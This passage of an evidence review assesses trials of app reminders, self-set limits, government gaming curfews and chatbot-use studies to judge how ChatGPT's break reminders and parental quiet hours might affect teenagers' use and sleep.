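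The reminder may not have been the most important part of the planning tool. Teenagers reached their limit in only about one session in ten, and on average they used 27% of the time they had planned. The authority suggests that simply setting a goal made them more aware of time. Or they may have chosen generous limits to avoid a second prompt. Someone who always picked the 45-minute maximum and left after 12 minutes would also use about 27%.

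The trial also produced the best figures on sleep. The gap between a teenager's last use of social media at night and first use the next morning grew by about 16 minutes in the planning group and 15 in the waiting group. It also grew slightly in the reflection group. Compared with that group, the gains were about 14 minutes for planning and 12 for waiting.

The overnight gap in app use can grow without the teenager sleeping any longer. A teenager who closes TikTok at 10.45 p.m. instead of 11 and then watches television until midnight appears to have gained 15 minutes of sleep. One who wakes at the usual time but waits a little longer before opening Snapchat also appears to have slept more.

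Well-being, satisfaction with social media and sense of connection to others didn't measurably change. Teenagers in the waiting group had a slightly weaker feeling that they overused social media, but those in the planning group did not.

The trial lasted only four weeks, the participants had volunteered, and the mix of boys and girls was uneven. The authority also worked with Grüning and Riedel, who have an interest in one sec's success. Still, the trial used records of use rather than teenagers' memories, and it assigned the tools at random.

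### Limits people set for themselves

Adults also use their phones less when they can set themselves limits in advance. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a randomised experiment that let participants limit their own future screen time. According to Brookings' *Digital addiction*, the experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

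The option to set limits substantially reduced use. REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction* reports a fall of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the limits, which were hard to override, from the effect of paying participants $2.50 for each hour they stayed off the apps.

Allcott and colleagues treat the use of limits as evidence of self-control problems, because people have reason to lock themselves out of Instagram tomorrow only if they expect to spend longer on it than they want. From this behaviour, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day according to REDEF.

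Those two numbers imply about 155 minutes of daily use. If the whole 22-minute fall came from the limits, they removed a little under half of the time people would rather not have spent. But the 31% comes from an economic model, so it depends on assumptions about how habits form and how well people predict their own behaviour.

Social media use also stayed lower after the temporary payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. If ChatGPT is habit-forming too, a few months of quiet hours could somewhat reduce a teenager's use even after they unlink the account. But the economists studied adults who were paid to use social media less, and a teenager may want to make up for time lost to a parent's block.

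Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues ran a much smaller trial, reported in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026), with 70 iPhone users whose average age was 26. Half of them got an app called Wellspent, which showed a full-screen reminder whenever they exceeded a session limit they had set. They could then quit or dismiss the reminder and continue.

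Over three weeks, the Wellspent group spent about 29 minutes less a day than the control group on the app each person considered most problematic. The margin of error puts the difference between 16 and 43 minutes. This is the strongest sign from these experiments that a reminder can reduce use without blocking anyone from an app.

However, the researchers had hoped for 108 participants, and one of the researchers worked for the company behind Wellspent. People in the Wellspent group rated their overall smartphone use as less problematic, but not their use of social media. A second paper from the trial, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, found no overall improvement in well-being or stress, though stress fell among people whose phone use was most problematic at the start.

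Wellspent's reminder and ChatGPT's look alike, but Wellspent users chose the app, the time limit and the style of the message. Those in the trial had also signed up to test a tool for using social media less. TikTok showed its prompts to teenagers who hadn't asked for them. Many people who get a default reminder don't want to stop, so results from volunteers probably overstate how well default reminders work.

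### Limits set by governments

In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., a rule similar to quiet hours. Neither children nor their parents could lift these restrictions.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) used data on about seven billion hours of play to compare the 11 weeks before China's playtime limits took effect with the 11 weeks after. The data came from Unity, a company whose software many game developers use. The share of accounts that played heavily in a given week, defined as more than four hours a day on six days of the week, rose from 0.77% before the limits to 0.88% after.

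The researchers don't think the rules backfired. The rise was well below the size they had decided in advance would matter, and play became heavier by similar or larger amounts in countries such as Belgium and Sweden during the same weeks. They also found no fall when they followed 10,000 individual accounts or examined a stricter Chinese rule from 2021.

The main weakness is that the data include adults, whom the rules didn't affect, and don't record anyone's age. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in the Unity data, stopping minors from playing would have cut the total by about 6%. But average weekly play per account rose by about 7%, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours, so the effect of even a rule that worked perfectly could have been very hard to detect.

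Wang studied young people directly in *Restricting Video Games in China* and got a different result. In August 2021 China banned minors from online games on weekdays and allowed them one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on weekend days and holidays. Wang used national surveys from before and after the change to compare high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 and 19. The minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to that of the older students.

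Their grades, study effort and health didn't measurably improve, and their self-rated well-being fell slightly. The results chart at the front of Wang's paper shows no gain in sleep either. Spending less time online evidently doesn't guarantee the benefits adults hope for when they restrict it.

Wang's data also have weaknesses. Each survey had fewer than 1,000 respondents of this age, and they reported their own internet use, so a 16-year-old who played on a parent's account might not have admitted it. But Wang could at least tell minors from adults, so the survey is better evidence of how the rule affected teenagers, while the Unity data are better evidence of whether it changed the games market as a whole.

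From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. A national youth survey suggests that in 2012 daily internet use fell more among teenagers covered by the ban than among older ones. *Protecting consumers from themselves* studied the ban using records of individual players' time and spending. It found that average use fell, but the effect was weaker for heavy gamers, and use rose among the heaviest.

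This is the opposite of the Danish result, in which heavy users cut back most. The results may differ because of who wanted the limit. The Danish teenagers had volunteered for an experiment and could always continue after six seconds, whereas the heaviest Korean gamers faced a ban they had strong reasons to resist.

A ban that starts at midnight can lengthen sleep only for teenagers who would otherwise be gaming then and who go to bed instead of switching to something else, such as videos. South Korea repealed the ban effective 1 January 2022 and kept a system in which parents choose the hours, according to ungovr's *South Korea*. That system is much more like ChatGPT's quiet hours than the ban was.

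### Whether people switch to something else

A limit on one app may save less time than it seems to because people may switch to another, and most of these experiments can't rule that out. The Wellspent trial reported time only on each person's most problematic app, so someone who replaced 29 minutes of Instagram with 29 minutes of YouTube would count as a success.

The Danish trial is better in this respect, because use fell on both TikTok and Snapchat, the two most popular apps, so the teenagers weren't just moving from one to the other. But one sec tracked only the phone and only the apps that participants had connected to it, and the authority couldn't check whether they had left any out. The app wouldn't have recorded a teenager watching the same videos on a laptop. Allcott and colleagues partly closed this gap by counting web browser use.

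Wang's survey is the most reassuring. Chinese teenagers' total internet use fell by almost an hour a day, so they didn't replace every hour of gaming with an hour of short videos. Wang also cites a study of rural teenagers who played far less on their phones after the 2021 rule and didn't appear to move to offline games.

About a third of minors still used a parent's account to get around the limits, according to reports from parents and students that Wang cites. Zendle and colleagues suggest that some players may also have switched from large companies' games, where the rules were enforced, to small companies' games, where they weren't. Their data come mostly from small companies, so this could help explain why they saw no decline.

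ChatGPT users can get around limits more easily than these gamers could, because a parent's quiet hours apply to one chatbot, while China's rules applied to every online game. The Chinese figures may therefore understate how many teenagers would switch to another chatbot. But a parent, unlike a government, may notice a teenager doing so.

### What the chatbot studies tested

Randomised trials with chatbots have mostly examined how chatting affects people rather than how to get them to stop. In the largest, a joint project by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025).

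The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and showed more signs of problematic use.

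The experiment doesn't show that a time limit would make heavy users less lonely, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, they might feel lonelier and also spend their evenings talking to ChatGPT. The data would link long chats to loneliness, although the breakup caused both. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because the breakup came later, and limiting chats to ten minutes wouldn't undo it.

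Long chats may still do harm. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening could lose touch with friends, and a limit might then help. The study can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to randomly assign a limit to some heavy users and not to others.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the two questions the team registered in advance. They concerned the voice and the topics, not whether people should spend less time chatting.

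Usage was also low, with participants averaging just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaging less than 28. Nobody's daily average came near the 90 minutes that reportedly trigger a break reminder, so the study doesn't cover the heavy use that the reminders are meant for.

People randomly assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. The way a chatbot talks can therefore change how long people use it. But among people who used ChatGPT for the same average amount of time, those with either voice were less lonely than those with text. A feature that increases use isn't necessarily worse for people, so time spent is a crude measure of harm.

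Among heavier users, impersonal conversations, on topics such as history or technology, were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on topics users chose freely. This might surprise a parent who worries only about teenagers confiding in ChatGPT late at night.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. For three weeks, some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while others played word games. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with other people after one and two weeks. These results are mildly reassuring about short daily chats, but the study didn't test the effect of cutting a heavy user's time by an hour.

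*Safety Nudges* (2026) is the closest study to a test of interruptions in ChatGPT, but it dealt with other risks and didn't test suggestions to take a break after a period of use. American adults who already used ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension that showed warnings during their chats. The study compared different weeks, and the paper acknowledges that people may have behaved differently because their tasks had changed or because they had realised the research was about risk.

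### Possible harms of reminders

Even interruptions that work have drawbacks. *Safety Nudges* cites earlier research in which interruptions increased stress and effort, and people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them. The paper recommends showing fewer redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. Reminding teenagers more often could therefore make each reminder less effective. A teenager who has tapped "Keep chatting" 20 times may no longer read the message, even when they need a break.

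The Danish trial shows a similar pattern on a small scale. In all three groups, teenagers were most likely to close the app when prompted on the first day. The rate then fell slightly and stayed fairly steady for the rest of the four weeks.

Some of those teenagers disliked the interruptions. One in the waiting group found it "stressful" that they couldn't get into social media faster, and others complained when they only wanted to answer a friend. But 10% of the waiting group and 5% of the planning group called the experience negative, while more than half of each group called it positive.

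Forced breaks could also make people more eager to resume. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* mentions earlier studies in which gamblers reported more craving after longer breaks and bet more after a machine had ended their session. The paper also analyzes Norwegian online gamblers, comparing the hour before a compulsory break with the hour after it. Longer breaks did not increase or decrease betting. This is somewhat reassuring for parents who use quiet hours, though the gambling breaks were much shorter than a night.

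Badly timed reminders probably pose the greatest risk to people in distress. A 15-year-old who has just told ChatGPT about self-harm might take "is this a good time for a break?" as a sign that they have said too much. They might also close the app and be alone with the problem. None of these experiments tested reminders on distressed teenagers, so this danger is plausible but unmeasured, as is the hoped-for benefit that a reminder would lead such a teenager to turn to a parent or friend.

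Quiet hours could be harsher in that situation because they end the conversation. Whether this is worse for the teenager depends on how ChatGPT would have responded. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT often failed to direct users in crisis to help, so losing access might sometimes be safer.

### How far the findings apply to teenagers on ChatGPT

Every one of these results needs some stretching before it fits a teenager on ChatGPT, though not by the same amount.

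| Evidence | Nearest ChatGPT tool | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling pop-ups | Break reminders | Players with money at stake, and only immediate stops counted |
| Wellspent reminders | Break reminders | Adults who had picked the app and the limit |
| Danish planning group | Break reminders | Teenagers set the time, and continuing took effort |
| *Digital Addiction* | Quiet hours | Adults restricted themselves |
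| Chinese and Korean rules | Quiet hours | The state set the hours, for all online games |
| MIT and OpenAI trial | Neither | Adults with short chats, and no assigned time limit |

Of these experiments, the Danish trial is the closest match for teenage ChatGPT users in age, but the furthest from ChatGPT's break reminder in timing. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint about the trial, describes it as a test of the idea that a decision at the moment of access can break a habit. The six-second wait worked mainly by preventing visits, cutting their number by 59%, though the remaining visits grew 40% longer. Those teenagers turned back before a visit began, whereas ChatGPT's reminder appears 90 minutes into one.

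Teenagers may also open ChatGPT for different reasons than Snapchat. The typical Danish participant opened Snapchat 25 times a day, and many of those visits were probably automatic. Someone who opens ChatGPT usually has a question in mind, so a delay might annoy them without stopping them. A delay could do more for a teenager who chats with it out of boredom.

The gambling study is closer to ChatGPT's reminder in timing, since both used messages that interrupt a long session. It suggests that few people would leave immediately and that the wording of the reminder makes some difference. It doesn't show how many would leave within five minutes or whether teenagers would respond like gamblers.

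The evidence on quiet hours is less direct. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* reviewed 32 studies and found that only four used blocking or removal, while ten helped people monitor their own use. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned parents to set a limit for their teenager. Project MYST asked families about limits they had already chosen, which is a much weaker test.

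Wang's result suggests that a firm block can reduce teenagers' use even when many evade it. But a 56-minute fall isn't possible for a teenager who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day, which is more than OpenAI's reported average. The closest measurement of how a parent's 10 p.m. block on ChatGPT might affect a teenager's sleep is the Danish gain of about a quarter of an hour, but those teenagers could still open every app all night.
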